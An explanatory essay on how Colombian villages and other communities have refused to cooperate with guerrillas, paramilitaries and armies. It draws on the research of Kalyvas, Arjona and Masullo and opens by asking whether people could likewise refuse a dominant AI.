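# Communities that refuse to cooperate with any armed group, and whether people could refuse a dominant AI

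## Why armed groups need civilians, and what it means to refuse them all

Noncooperation in civil war is civilians' organized refusal to give armed groups information, supplies, recruits, labour or obedience. Most people in a war zone obey whoever controls their village, or they leave. But some communities have stayed and refused to cooperate with guerrillas, paramilitaries and the national army alike. Colombia has the best-documented cases, and researchers have described related ones in the Philippines, Mozambique, Uganda and Afghanistan.

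These communities have no weapons, so any power they have over armed groups comes from the groups' dependence on them. Whether people could refuse a dominant AI is a newer and much more speculative question, but it also concerns dependence. A dominant AI here means an AI system, or a coordinated group of them, that has more power over a place than any human organization there and does not answer to humans. No such AI exists to study, but there are decades of evidence from civil wars.

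### War without front lines

Irregular war is fighting in which at least one side avoids open battle and hides among civilians. In *A Theory of Irregular War I*, the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas (2006) identifies it by its lack of front lines. In some places the government's troops and officials move safely day and night. In others the insurgents keep the government out so completely that it can't collect taxes or draft young men. In the contested areas between these, people answer to both sides at once. In the German-occupied Soviet Union, for instance, a garrison might hold a village in name while partisans came at night to raid it and take reprisals.

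The soldiers' main difficulty is telling insurgents from civilians, which Kalyvas calls the identification problem. He cites a CIA estimate that fewer than 1 per cent of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 made contact with the insurgents. Insurgents have a similar worry, because a neighbour or a planted agent can give them away. Between 1942 and 1944 the French Resistance lost more people to betrayal from within than to German action.

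Information is the most valuable thing civilians have, because they know who sleeps where and can help either side find its enemies. Fighters also need to eat and hide. Kalyvas quotes an IRA man who said that his organization would have been irrelevant without the community that fed it, sheltered it and looked away. Armed groups also get most of their recruits and money from the area where they operate. Ana Arjona (2014), in *Civilian Resistance to Rebel Governance*, studied a random sample of 38 Colombian communities and found that armed groups took some tax or contribution in about 90 per cent or more of the cases where they ruled. They also ordered residents to build and repair roads. Berman and Matanock (2015), in *The Empiricists' Insurgency*, conclude from newer data, much of it from Iraq and Afghanistan, that the older literature was right to treat civilians as essential to insurgency,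 though not always right about how they affect the outcome.

An armed group can get much of this by force, but not all of it. Arjona points out that no ruler can watch everyone all the time, and civilians whom a group abuses can help its enemy take the area. So groups need at least some willing cooperation, which gives civilians something to bargain with.

Armed groups do not need the same thing from everyone. In Kalyvas's account, an armed group wants active help from a few committed people and, from the rest, passive help that goes to it alone. It would rather have a little help from a village that helps nobody else than share the village with its rival, and it ranks neutrality low for the same reason. The least it will settle for is that nobody betrays it to the enemy. A community that refuses all sides and keeps its word offers each of them this minimum, but a commander has no easy way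 to check. Armed groups often read plain noncompliance as help for the other side. They also have reason to punish it early, because one village's shirking may encourage worse elsewhere.

### Why people usually go along with whoever is in control

Scholars of civil war generally expect that the more firmly an armed group controls a place, the more the people there will help it, whatever they thought of it beforehand. In Kalyvas's account, insurgents take a village and residents begin to help them. When the army drives the insurgents out, the same residents help the army, even if they liked the insurgents better. If the army stays long enough, their preferences may shift towards it too. Something close to this happened in Peru's Ené Valley, where the population "joined" the Shining Path guerrillas after they took the valley in 1988, then joined the militias against them when the army began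 to retake it in 1991.

The main reason is that the group in control can punish people, while its absent rival cannot. It can also protect people from the rival's reprisals, which makes helping it safer than helping anyone else. Kalyvas adds several slower effects. A ruler with a secure hold can register inhabitants and watch newcomers, and only such a ruler can deliver on promises like land reform. It also looks like the probable winner. Boys grow up knowing only one army to join, and their families then have a son in it. Outsiders come to treat the whole village as enemy territory, which pushes even lukewarm residents towards the group that holds it.

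Kalyvas accepts that popular support can also help a group gain control, especially early in a war. His better evidence that control itself leads people to collaborate comes from forced resettlement, where an army moved people into its own zone without waiting for their sympathies to change. In Vietnam, resettlement made many peasants *more* sympathetic to the Vietcong, yet most of them collaborated with the government once they lived in its camps. His other evidence is a large collection of episodes from many wars, which he himself describes as anecdotal. It supports the general tendency well but is weaker evidence of how many villages depart from it.

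Going along with an armed group also reveals little about what people want. Kalyvas retells the story of the Vietnamese village of Hiep Hoa, where a farmer might attend a communist rally at midnight and vote in a government election the next morning. The local Vietcong reported that 90 per cent of villagers actively backed the revolution, while the village chief reported that more than 95 per cent had voted, nearly all for anti-communists. Estimates of the share of a population that actively supports any side in a civil war tend to be around 5 per cent, although it was nearer a third in the parts of El Salvador that the political scientist Elisabeth Wood studied. Most civilians in Colombia also try to stay neutral. Wanting to stay out of a war is therefore common, but it is unusual for a whole village to organize to do so.

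### Obeying, supporting, fleeing, resisting

Arjona identifies four broad choices for civilians when an armed group arrives: support it voluntarily, obey it passively, oppose it or flee. In *The Power of Staying Put*, a study of the Colombian village of San José de Apartadó, Juan Masullo (2015) arranges these choices as a decision tree. People either leave or stay, and those who stay may withdraw from public life, cooperate or resist. Cooperation is obedience if the group ordered it, as when a farmer hands over a sack of rice on demand, and support if it did not, as when he walks to the camp to report a stranger. Resistance may be violent, as when villagers form a militia, or nonviolent.

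Refusing every side is a form of nonviolent resistance. It is easy to overlook because some scholars have treated staying in a conflict area as a strong sign that a person will collaborate with the stronger group. It is full resistance, meaning opposition to an armed group's rule altogether. Arjona classes grumbling or dodging a curfew as partial resistance because it opposes only particular acts of an armed ruler.

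*Noncooperation* means withholding what armed groups get from people. In 1997, for example, residents of San José pledged to provide no strategic or material goods to any armed group.

*Neutrality* means taking no side, and a neutral community can still be subject to considerable armed rule. In Medio Atrato, in the department of Chocó, a community council told a FARC guerrilla unit that the community was neutral and that its statutes barred all armed actors, including the army, from its houses and school. According to Arjona, the FARC accepted these rules and continued to control public order in the area.

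*Civilian autonomy* is a community's ability to run its own affairs while armed groups are present. A paramilitary commander who lived near an indigenous community in Puerto Gaitán, in the department of Meta, offered it weapons and help setting up a cooperative. Its leaders believed that accepting would end their autonomy, so they found ways to decline, and they kept the paramilitaries at bay for more than 15 years.

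*Self-protection* is the widest of these terms and covers anything civilians do to reduce the violence they suffer, from hiding to negotiating. It doesn't require refusing an armed group anything. In a settlement in Caquetá under firm FARC control, where nobody had refused the guerrillas anything, a local leader argued that drug addicts were ill, like people with malaria, and should not die for it. The guerrillas began expelling addicts instead of killing them. Usage varies, and in *Resisting War*, Oliver Kaplan (2017) groups avoidance, deception, protest and negotiation as "autonomy" strategies, though a family can hide from soldiers without governing itself.

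### The problem of going first

Refusal endangers each person who takes part, but the whole village benefits, including households that took no risk. Economists and political scientists call this a collective action problem, and Arjona regards resistance to an armed group's rule as a whole as a classic example.

Suppose a successful refusal would be worth *B* to every household in a village of 100, whether or not the household joined in. Joining has a downside *c*, which is mostly the risk of reprisal. A household's decision changes the result only if it tips the effort from failure to success, which has probability *p*. A household that considers only its own interest joins if *pB* is greater than *c*. In a village of 100, *p* is usually small, so everyone may hold back even if *B* is much larger than *c* and all of them would be better off if they all refused.

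But refusing is not always equally dangerous, and Arjona's account of armed groups suggests why. A group loses little by killing one dissenter, but killing most of a village destroys any prospect of willing support there, damages the group's reputation elsewhere and may bring a strong response from the state. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a group would attack at most five households. A family that refuses alone will almost certainly be attacked. If all 100 families in a village refuse, each has a one in twenty chance of being attacked. Refusing is therefore safer when many families do it, but someone has to go first, and no family can be sure that the others will follow.

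Even after a refusal has begun well, households can cheat. If 99 households refuse, the hundredth could quietly sell food to the guerrillas, earn some goodwill and still enjoy whatever safety the others had won. A village can probably survive a few such sales. Secret informing is a worse threat because, as Kalyvas observes, the damage depends little on the number of informers. The Vietcong were content with one or two in a government-held hamlet. One person can therefore undo a village's pledge to keep information from all sides, and the neighbours may never learn who it was.

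Masullo thinks none of the usual explanations of risky collective action is sufficient. Participants had no obvious material reward, and the opportunities that draw people into protest elsewhere were mostly absent. They may have resisted partly because obedience was no longer safe. The expectation that people obey whoever is in control assumes that obedience brings protection, but where several groups fight over one village, obeying one invites punishment from another. A resident of San José told Masullo that the violence of the time made people resist. But violence of that kind drove many of their neighbours to flee, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

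### The war in Colombia and its village councils

Colombia's war began in the 1960s. Peasant self-defence groups left over from an earlier civil war, La Violencia, formed the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a Marxist guerrilla army that set out to take power. A second guerrilla group, the National Liberation Army (ELN), appeared around the same time. From the mid-1970s the guerrillas grew using money from drugs, kidnapping and extortion. Regional elites who felt threatened by them formed paramilitary groups, which spread across the country between the 1980s and the early 2000s. The paramilitaries got their money from drug trafficking and from landlords and companies, some of whom paid under duress. The national army failed to fight the paramilitaries and often worked with them.

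The years around 2000 were among the worst of the conflict. Between 1998 and 2002 Colombia recorded 898 massacres, most of them committed by paramilitaries, and the national homicide rate reached 69.7 per 100,000. Many paramilitaries demobilized between 2003 and 2006, while a government offensive pushed the FARC back into remote areas. Soldiers also committed grave abuses in this period, including murdering civilians and presenting them as guerrillas killed in combat.

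The armed groups' ideological differences could matter less to villagers than one might expect. Arjona found that the FARC and the paramilitaries governed communities in very similar ways, down to rules about hair, skirts and sexual conduct. The state usually remained present under armed rule, and both sides preferred to control mayors and councils and direct their spending.

The government and the FARC opened formal peace talks in 2012 and signed an agreement in September 2016. Voters rejected it by 50.2 to 49.8 per cent that October. The two sides revised it, and Congress ratified the new version at the end of November. The FARC stopped fighting as a single organization, but armed groups remained in the countryside. The ELN was not a party to the agreement, some FARC fighters refused to disarm or later rearmed, and armed successors of the paramilitaries stayed active.

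Through most of these decades, many villages had a junta de acción comunal, an elected neighbourhood or village council with no military role. Tobon (2023) traces the councils to a United Nations declaration and to pilot projects that the sociologist Orlando Fals Borda and the priest Camilo Torres championed, before Law 19 of 1958 gave the councils a legal basis. Torres later joined the ELN and died fighting for it. *Ley 2166 de 2021* (Congreso de Colombia, 2021) replaced a 2002 statute on the juntas. Article 7 defines the junta as a civic, social and community organization, and the law's aims include community development, peaceful coexistence and reconciliation through participatory democracy. Membership is voluntary and open to local residents.

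The juntas were designed to help neighbours pursue local development together and deal with the state, not to stand up to guerrillas or soldiers. But they also give a village leaders it has chosen and a habit of meeting, and Kaplan argues that this kind of local organization makes both open and hidden resistance to armed groups possible. The peace researcher Helga Malmin Binningsbø reports in her review of his book that Colombian municipalities with many juntas tended to have lower homicide rates, though this could also be because juntas survive more easily in less violent places.

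## How trusted local institutions make collective refusal possible

A good village council can help people refuse to cooperate with armed men, even though it cannot keep them out. Ana Arjona argues that an armed group takes over as much of village life as it can until people resist, and that villages that trust their rules and leaders can resist most strongly. Often they don't need to resist openly, because the group expects trouble and demands less.

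### How far an armed group extends its rule

Arjona, in *Rebelocracy* (2016), assumes that an armed group wants above all to hold territory, and after that to get recruits, money and contacts out of it. Clear rules help with both. They make it easier to notice who is helping the enemy, and people obey more willingly when they know what to expect. So a group that plans to stay wants some kind of order, and it would rather run a lot of village life than a little. (Groups that are fighting off a rival, or can't discipline their own men, often think only of the short term and keep to no rules at all.)

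Arjona calls the narrower kind of order *aliocracy*, from the Latin for "other". The armed group keeps public order and collects taxes or food, and leaves everything else to others, such as village leaders, indigenous authorities or the state. Under *rebelocracy*, the group also regulates politics, the economy or private conduct. Arjona uses this word for paramilitary rule too, although the paramilitaries were not rebels.

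Armed groups usually start by settling a community's disputes and then extend their rule to other matters. In 90 per cent of the rebelocracies in Arjona's 2014 sample, the armed group ran its own system of justice. People brought it quarrels over land boundaries, inheritances and damage done by animals, and women asked fighters to make fathers provide for their children. Every quarrel taken to the commander adds to his authority and leaves the village's own leaders with less to do. Arjona therefore treats the institutions that settle disputes as the most important. If villagers already have someone whose rulings they follow, they have little reason to take their quarrels to a commander.

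The limits of an armed group's rule can take years to settle. The FARC arrived in the indigenous community of Caño Mochuelo in 1987, and the commander invited residents to several meetings. The community's leaders insisted on keeping their own politics and organization, and the FARC accepted this for about three years. Around 1990, a new commander tried to intervene more and threatened the community. The leaders met him and explained their institutions again. The FARC then tried to win over some residents as allies, but the community noticed and expelled them from its political organizations. The guerrillas returned to limited rule for many more years.

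The people of Caño Mochuelo could believably threaten to disobey as a group. If the FARC had insisted on governing them, most would probably have refused and kept refusing. A commander who believes this has to weigh the gains from governing the village against the trouble of forcing it to submit, and he may settle for food, taxes and quiet.

### What makes the threat believable

Arjona calls local rules and authorities high-quality institutions when they are both legitimate and effective, meaning that most people think them rightful and most obey them. If a village respects its old customs but no longer follows them, its institutions are legitimate but not effective. Where one ethnic group dominates another, the rules may be effective, but the dominated group doesn't accept them as rightful. Arjona counts both cases as low quality because either village would find it hard to stand together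 against an armed group.

Institutions of this kind give people a reason to resist, because those who like how their village is run have something to lose when an armed group starts changing the rules. Where a village is run badly, people may welcome the change. In the settlement in Caquetá where a leader pleaded for the lives of drug addicts, most residents were migrants from different parts of the country, with no shared customs and almost no state presence. The FARC governed instead, and many residents supported it. They still bargained over details, and one result was a beer tax that paid the schoolteachers' salaries. But they were asking the guerrillas to govern differently, and had no earlier order of their own that they wanted to restore.

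Good institutions also help people act together. Each family that refuses takes a risk for everyone else's benefit, so wanting to resist is not enough. A community that already settles its quarrels and manages common work has shared rules about who owes what to whom. People have seen their neighbours keep promises, so they trust one another more. When leaders whom most people obey propose a refusal, each family has some reason to expect that the others will follow. A divided community may not even agree on what to refuse.

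In Arjona's theory, the same institutions make people want to resist and enable them to do so, which makes it hard to tell from the outcome whether the wish or the ability mattered more. The theory gives a village little chance of resisting an armed group's rule as a whole if it values its own rules but is badly organized, or if it is well organized but does not care who governs.

### When people should resist openly

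Arjona uses the quality of local institutions and the scope of an armed group's rule to predict whether people will resist only particular acts (partial resistance) or the group's rule as a whole (full resistance).

| Local institutions before the group arrived | Group rules narrowly (aliocracy) | Group rules broadly (rebelocracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | Partial resistance | Partial resistance |
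| High quality | Partial resistance | Full resistance |

People everywhere grumble, evade and ask for exceptions, but they can be expected to attempt full resistance only where a group tries to govern broadly a community that already governs itself well. Under aliocracy, where the group controls little beyond security and taxes, the rules people care about mostly survive, and few would risk their lives to get rid of a tax. Where institutions are poor, people may hate the group's rule but have no agreed alternative or way to organize.

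If the theory is right, full resistance should also be rare. Armed groups learn which communities are likely to fight for their institutions, and usually limit their rule there to avoid a confrontation. A trade union that everyone expects to strike may get its pay rise without striking. Similarly, a village's capacity to refuse may show up only in what an armed group never tries to do there. A count of open refusals would badly understate how much power civilians have.

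Open confrontations should occur mainly when an armed group misjudges a village or values it enough to fight the residents for it.

This makes the theory hard to test. Arjona would expect a village with a strong council to be quiet, with a few undemanding guerrillas nearby, but it would look the same if the guerrillas had never wanted to govern it. The useful evidence comes from comparing many villages, and from cases where researchers can show that a group tried to extend its rule and then stopped.

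### An illustration of shared risk

An example with invented numbers shows how many households must refuse before refusing is worth the risk, and when an armed group is better off settling for limited rule.

In a hypothetical village of 200 households, each household that lives under an armed group's full set of rules loses 10 units a year in unpaid work, fines and lost freedom. A household that the group punishes loses 100 units. The group is willing to punish at most 10 households, and picks them at random from those that refuse. If *n* households refuse, and *n* is at least 10, each has a 10/*n* chance of being punished, so its expected loss is 1,000/*n*. Refusing is worthwhile once more than 100 households refuse, because the expected loss is then smaller than the 10 units each would lose by obeying.

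| Households refusing | Risk to each | Expected loss | Cost of obeying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100 | 10 | Obey |
| 10 | 100% | 100 | 10 | Obey |
| 50 | 20% | 20 | 10 | Obey |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 10 | Either |
| 150 | 6.7% | 6.7 | 10 | Refuse |
| 200 | 5% | 5 | 10 | Refuse |

The same village can settle into either universal obedience or universal refusal. When everyone obeys, no household has reason to refuse alone, because it would save 10 units but certainly lose 100. Once everyone refuses, a household that went back to obeying would lose 10 units to avoid an expected loss of 5, so it does better to keep refusing. Refusal can also survive some desertion. If 20 households obey, the other 180 each have an expected loss of about 5.6 units, which is still less than the 10 they would lose by obeying. But a refusal that starts with 60 households will shrink, because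 each of them would do better to obey, while one that starts with 140 will grow.

Good institutions make refusal easier in two ways. If villagers value their own rules so highly that living under the group's rules leaves them 20 units worse off instead of 10, refusing becomes worthwhile once more than 50 households refuse. And an assembly whose decisions people follow can take the village from nobody refusing to nearly everybody refusing in one evening. Without an assembly, families would have to join one at a time, and the group would almost certainly punish the first ones.

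The limit of 10 punishments comes from the group's side of the calculation. Suppose that full rule over the village is worth 100 units to the group, limited rule is worth 60, and the group loses 4 units in goodwill and reputation for each household it punishes. Full rule is worth 40 units more than limited rule, so the group has no reason to punish more than 10 households to get it. If the refusal would collapse after three punishments, the group will repress, because it ends up with 88 units instead of 60. If the refusal would outlast all ten, the group would lose 40 units and still have only limited rule, leaving it with 20, so it would do better to accept limited rule from the beginning.

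If an armed group knew that a village would keep refusing to cooperate, it would punish nobody, but usually it doesn't know. Justino's *Civilian Action in Conflict Settings* cites Arjona's finding that armed groups used violence partly as a "measurement tool", to find out how well a community could act together. So even a village strong enough to refuse successfully may lose people while the group is finding this out.

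In this example, good institutions will not always be enough. If the village sits on a smuggling route and full rule is worth 400 units more to the group than limited rule, the group will punish up to 100 households. Even if all 200 households refuse, each then faces a one in two risk of punishment, so obeying is the better choice however well organized they are.

Two of the assumptions make refusal look easier than it is. The first is that a family that obeys gains nothing from its neighbours' refusal. But if the refusal succeeds, families that obeyed are also freed from the group's rule, which brings back the temptation to let others take the risk. The second is that the group chooses its victims at random. Armed groups often target leaders, as they did in many of the communities that Arjona's team visited. If the ten victims are the people who organized the refusal, the other families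 are fairly safe and the organizers bear nearly all the risk. Such a village needs institutions that can replace a leader quickly and people brave enough to take the post.

### Open refusal in Toribío

The main case of full resistance in Arjona's 2014 paper is Toribío, an indigenous territory in the mountains of Cauca, in south-western Colombia. Most of its people are Nasa. They belong to the Regional Indigenous Council of Cauca, a movement that began in 1971 to recover indigenous land and strengthen the *cabildos*, the councils through which indigenous communities govern themselves. By 2005 the movement had about 115 cabildos and 60,000 hectares of recovered land. Toribío's residents widely obeyed the cabildos and regarded their own laws as part of who they were.

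The FARC came to Toribío in the early 1980s and tried to regulate many parts of life. People ignored many of its rules, and a resident told Arjona that the rules disappeared over time. Later the region became more important to the war. The FARC attacked the town repeatedly to keep the police away, and it also wanted to subdue a population whose independence it saw as a threat.

In 2004 a FARC commander stopped the mayor, Arquímedes Vitonás Noscué, who was on his way home from Caquetá, and asked why he had not resigned, as the FARC had ordered all mayors to do. The mayor replied that he obeyed the community, which had elected him. The FARC kidnapped him. The indigenous communities of Cauca had set up the Indigenous Guard in 2001, an unarmed volunteer force of some 6,000 people under the authority of the cabildos. About 400 of its members searched the mountains until they found the kidnappers.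 They surrounded the guerrillas, carrying only their ceremonial canes, and demanded the mayor's release. The FARC let him go.

Arjona thinks the guerrillas had no real choice. Killing 400 people would have been a political disaster for them and would probably have brought a drastic response from the government. When a FARC attack killed 119 civilians in Chocó in 2002, the attention was so damaging that the unit responsible publicly lamented what had happened. Like the 200 households in the numerical example, the guards relied on their numbers for protection, since a few of them would have been easy to kill.

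They applied the same rule to the state. When the army later refused to leave the territory, at least a thousand residents gathered to remove the soldiers physically. The community kept refusing every armed side for years despite severe violence. But Toribío had help that few Colombian villages could count on. A single village, even one with an excellent junta, could not have sent 400 people into the mountains. Toribío could draw on guards from many communities, and it belonged to a regional movement with decades of experience confronting landowners and governments.

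Arjona's other example of full resistance is a smaller place in Nudo de Paramillo, a remote natural park at least a day's journey from the municipal capital. Migrants founded it in the 1970s and ran a large cooperative with clear rules for solving problems. At one point they owned more than a thousand cows in common. When the FARC began coming to their meetings and telling them where they could go, the residents went to the commander and told him they had always governed themselves and did not want his militiamen. After an argument with threats and insults, he agreed to leave the cooperative alone.

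Under this agreement, the villagers successfully refused to be governed by the armed group, but they still cooperated with it. They offered to give the commander information if he needed it and went on making contributions. He warned them that the deal would end if he caught anyone helping the army. Arjona's theory explains resistance to an armed group's *rule*, and a community can keep its own rule by giving the group food and information.

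The theory applies most directly to places that one armed group controls. Arjona notes that most organized resistance in Colombia emerged after long and intense violence, not in response to a group's attempt to govern. Communities such as San José de Apartadó, which refused several groups while those groups were killing people, are therefore not quite the cases she set out to explain. Her account of why some villages can act together may still apply to them, but fear of being killed gave them a reason to resist that had little to do with protecting their institutions.

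### Evidence from many communities

Striking cases like Toribío can't show how common such resistance is or whether good institutions make it more likely. Arjona's 2014 paper on resistance used a random sample of 38 communities, which gave 106 pairs of a community and an armed group. She also drew on interviews from 15 communities she had chosen for other reasons, but based her statistics only on the random sample.

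In that sample, 29 per cent of the communities had high-quality institutions. About 30 per cent of the cases were aliocracies and almost 50 per cent were rebelocracies. In the remaining 20 per cent, the armed groups made no rules for civilians, often because they were fighting one another. This is the pattern one would expect if armed groups wanted broad rule and sometimes failed to get it.

The 29 per cent is a share of communities, while the 30 per cent is a share of yearly records of a group's presence, so their closeness doesn't show that the well-governed communities were the ones living under aliocracy. Arjona also reports that every case she found of organized resistance that began before violence broke out was in a community with a history of good institutions. This fits the theory, but we can't say how much good institutions raised the odds of resistance without knowing how many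 similar communities faced broad rule and gave in. She presents the paper's evidence as showing that the argument is plausible.

The work behind Arjona's book is larger, and *Wartime Institutions* (Arjona 2014) describes how she collected much of the evidence in 2010 and 2012. She chose municipalities from different regions where an armed group had been present at some time in the previous four decades. She sorted localities by a rough measure of how much armed groups had intervened, based on a short survey of local informants, then picked two to four at random in each municipality. Her team brought together people from different walks of life, usually including a teacher, a merchant, a local leader and an elderly person. The group drew up a timeline of important events and worked out how local institutions had changed, and researchers then interviewed each participant separately.

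The resulting dataset covers 71 communities and 11 armed groups, with 1,328 yearly observations. When Arjona's team asked who had been in charge, allowing more than one answer, respondents named armed groups in about 55 per cent of cases, state authorities in 32 per cent and civilian leaders in 18 per cent. The same armed groups became judges in some places but not in others. People took quarrels over land borders to the guerrillas or paramilitaries in roughly half the communities, and to the mayor or the police in most of the rest.

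By the time Arjona published *Rebelocracy*, the evidence covered 74 communities. She used statistical models to relate the quality of local institutions to the kind of order that emerged, and examined the effects of competition between armed groups and poor discipline within them. She concluded that the theory holds across Colombia. In a review of Arjona's work, Shesterinina (2018) notes that Arjona collected the detailed data on social order after developing the theory. This makes the result more convincing, since she could not have shaped the theory to fit those data.

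The number of observations makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A village that lived under the FARC for twenty years counts as twenty observations, but these largely repeat the same information. The test effectively rests on several dozen communities, which is still far more than in earlier research, most of which consisted of studies of places already famous for resistance.

### Two neighbouring villages in Viotá

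Statistical comparisons can't rule out that well-governed villages differ from others in some way nobody measured. Arjona (2016), in *Institutions, Civilian Resistance, and Wartime Social Order*, tries to reduce this uncertainty by comparing three villages in Viotá, a municipality in the central Andes. The most revealing contrast is between two she calls Librea and Zama. They lie less than two kilometres apart, and the FARC controlled both for about twelve years.

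In Librea the FARC guerrillas made the final decision in every dispute, including divorces and inheritances. They decided what the shops could sell and when people had to be at home, and they expelled residents they did not want. A local leader told Arjona that "the FARC were everything in this village". In Zama the peasant leaders continued to judge disputes and hold the meetings where the village made its decisions. The FARC tried to take over these matters too, but the community limited its involvement each time.

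The two villages shared much of their history. From the 1930s to the 1950s, Viotá had one of Colombia's strongest agrarian movements. Justino recounts that peasants on its large estates organized against working conditions close to slavery, and that the area became the centre of Colombian communism. The movement created its own ways of guaranteeing property, settling disputes and governing. Community organizing later weakened in Librea as people became more prosperous, but it stayed strong in Zama. So when the FARC arrived, Zama still had working institutions, while Librea had mostly lost them.

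Arjona treats Viotá as a natural experiment, a situation in which events rather than a researcher have made otherwise similar places different. She traces how the villages came to differ to show that the causes had little to do with the war. The comparison rules out several rival explanations, because the armed group was the same and two villages so close together can't have differed much in climate, distance from the capital or military value. Dislike of the FARC's politics is not a good explanation either, since the FARC had links to the Communist Party and Zama's own institutions came out of a communist movement. People there could share much of the guerrillas' outlook and still not want to be governed by them.

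Leadership is harder to rule out as an explanation. Zama also had forceful leaders, who might have held off the FARC in any village. Arjona considers this and concludes that the institutions mattered more. But good institutions tend to produce capable leaders, who then keep the institutions going, so comparing two or three villages can't fully separate the two effects.

Zama's autonomy also had limits. The leader who told Arjona that the FARC "didn't rule us" said in the same interview that people had to obey in certain ways because the guerrillas had the weapons. The FARC demanded, among other things, that nobody talk to the army. Like the cooperative in Nudo de Paramillo, Zama lived under aliocracy and fell short of refusing all sides.

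### Whether the institutions came first

Arjona needs to show that good institutions limited armed rule, and not that armed rule weakened institutions. Her evidence about what a village was like before an armed group arrived comes largely from people's memories, sometimes of events decades earlier. Those people also know what happened afterwards, which may distort what they remember. Residents may recall their old council as better than it was if the village kept the FARC at a distance, or as worse if the FARC took over.

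Arjona accepts that memory is a problem, but replies that Colombia has no archives that record such changes, even for a few communities. She used timelines to tie people's recollections to events they could date, and checked group discussions against individual interviews and written sources. To compare the quality of institutions between communities, she used short surveys in which people responded to vignettes, which are small invented situations. These precautions should catch mistakes about dates and individual lapses. They are less likely to catch a false story that a whole village has come to believe about itself, because people would tell it both in the group session and in private interviews.

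Armed groups also change local organizations once they arrive. In *Local Institutions and Armed Group Presence in Colombia*, Gáfaro, Ibáñez and Justino (2014) used a national household survey to study 222 rural communities. They compared neighbouring communities that had similar social and economic conditions but differed in whether an armed group was present. People took part in local organizations more where there was an armed group, mainly because they went to more meetings of political organizations, but they had less say in decisions. The effect was stronger where the group had stayed longer.

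Gáfaro and colleagues conclude that armed groups were capturing these organizations by installing their own leaders and bringing in supporters as members. In some places, fighters forced residents to attend junta meetings. High attendance can therefore reflect fear as well as good organization, and counting meetings held during the war would make local institutions look strong in some of the most thoroughly captured villages.

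This finding and Arjona's theory can both be right if armed groups capture weak institutions and meet resistance from strong ones. Arjona measures whether people considered their institutions rightful and obeyed them *before* the group arrived, and her team reconstructed each institution's history to separate this from what happened later. She also describes armed groups infiltrating juntas as a normal step in building a rebelocracy. Still, the capture that Gáfaro and colleagues found makes the memory problem worse, because someone who lived for ten years under a captured junta may find it hard to say what it was like beforehand.

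Gáfaro and colleagues' design also has a weakness, which can be seen in Viotá. Comparing neighbouring communities removes the influence of other local institutions only if those institutions change gradually from one community to the next. Between Librea and Zama, they changed sharply in less than two kilometres. If an armed group chooses one neighbour over the other because of such a difference, part of what caused the choice will look like an effect of the group's presence.

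The most serious objection, which Gáfaro and colleagues raise, is that armed groups choose where to go. They may prefer villages with weak institutions because these are easier to capture, or they may target strong institutions in order to destroy or use them. Arjona compares kinds of rule only among villages where a group was present, so villages that armed groups avoided entirely don't enter her results. But the groups' choices could still bias those results in either direction. If the FARC entered well-organized villages only when the land was valuable, it would have tried especially hard to govern them, and Arjona's figures would understate the effect of institutions. If it merely passed through such villages and settled in the weak ones, it might have ruled the strong ones lightly for lack of interest, and the figures would overstate the effect.

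Her best answer is the order of events in particular places. In Zama, Caño Mochuelo and Nudo de Paramillo, the FARC tried to govern more of village life, met organized opposition and drew back. It would not have tried if it had no interest in ruling these places. These cases can't prove that the same thing happened in every community in the sample, but they fit what the theory predicts, and a preference for weak villages alone doesn't explain them.

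In *Rebelocracy*, Arjona also uses an instrumental variable, which is a factor that made some villages' institutions better for reasons unconnected with the war. She can then check whether those villages ended up with lighter armed rule. Indigenous traditions of self-government are an obvious possibility, since many are far older than the FARC, and Arjona examines their connection with institutional quality. But the method works only if the factor influences armed groups solely through local institutions. Indigenous communities in Colombia also have distinctive land rights and the backing of regional movements, and a commander might leave them alone for either reason.

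Shesterinina points out that even if good institutions restrain armed groups, it is not clear how much opposition a village needs to change a group's mind. She also notes that the theory assumes armed groups have some idea of how strongly a community would resist. The attempts in Zama and Caño Mochuelo suggest that commanders often find this out by trying.

*Preventing Rebel Resurgence after Civil War* reports the nearest thing to an experiment, a field trial of ComunPaz, an inexpensive programme in rural areas that the FARC had dominated before it demobilized. The programme helped state officials and community authorities work together on security and justice. It improved how communities resolved disputes, and it appears to have reduced people's trust in armed groups and their reliance on them. This is good evidence for one step in Arjona's argument, that people have less use for an armed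 group's justice when they have better justice of their own. It is weaker evidence about refusal, because no longer taking disputes to an armed group is much less dangerous than disobeying one that controls the village.

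## Why some communities refuse openly, some by agreement and some in disguise

Arjona's theory fits best where one armed group is in control, but most organized refusal in Colombia began in places that several groups were fighting over. In his doctoral thesis, *A theory of civilian noncooperation with armed groups* (2017), Juan Masullo explains when people in such places decide to refuse every side. In later work he examines why some communities declare their refusal publicly, while others negotiate or disguise it.

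### When people want to refuse and when they can

Masullo argues that people start to want noncooperation when control of their area is shifting, violence against civilians has recently jumped, and they expect to become targets whatever they do, even if they obey the strongest group.

Many people in this position flee or try to avoid notice. To refuse together, they also need leaders and what Masullo calls associational space, any setting where people meet and plan, such as a church or a junta. Communities are more likely to have these if they have mobilized before or have outside support.

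Masullo found these conditions "individually necessary and jointly sufficient", meaning that a campaign began wherever all of them were present and nowhere that any was missing. He compared communities that refused with others that did not, so the claim rests on more than famous successes. The belief that attack is unavoidable is the hardest condition to check, because people who took a great risk and survived may well remember having had no choice, even if they thought otherwise at the time.

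Refusals of this kind are unusual, but *Violent or non-violent action?* (Jentzsch and Masullo, 2022) reports that more than 50 rural communities in Colombia have resisted armed groups without violence. For *Refusing to Cooperate with Armed Groups* (2021), Masullo built a database of Colombian campaigns. The same conditions preceded public, negotiated and disguised refusals, so something else must explain which form a refusal takes.

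### Three ways of refusing

Masullo (2020), in *Civilian Contention in Civil War*, sorts refusals by how directly they confront the armed groups.

| Form | What the community tells the armed groups | What the groups agree to | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblique | Nothing, because the refusal looks like some other activity | Nothing | Joppaz, a youth project in San Carlos, 2000 |
| Pacted | That it will help no side, in talks held before it declares its refusal | Terms for dealing with the community | Peasant Worker Association of the Carare River, 1987 |
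| Unilateral | That it will help no side, in a public declaration | Nothing | Peace Community of San José de Apartadó, 1997 |

In pacted noncooperation, the community refuses to help an armed group and negotiates only how the two will deal with each other, for instance how they will investigate an accusation that a villager has informed. In San José, by contrast, the villagers wrote the rules alone. Former fighters told Masullo that the declaration largely took them by surprise.

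Each form of refusal has its own weakness. A community that refuses openly gives a commander an obvious target. If it makes a pact with him, he can break it. If it disguises its refusal, he has little to punish, but the community has no promise to hold him to.

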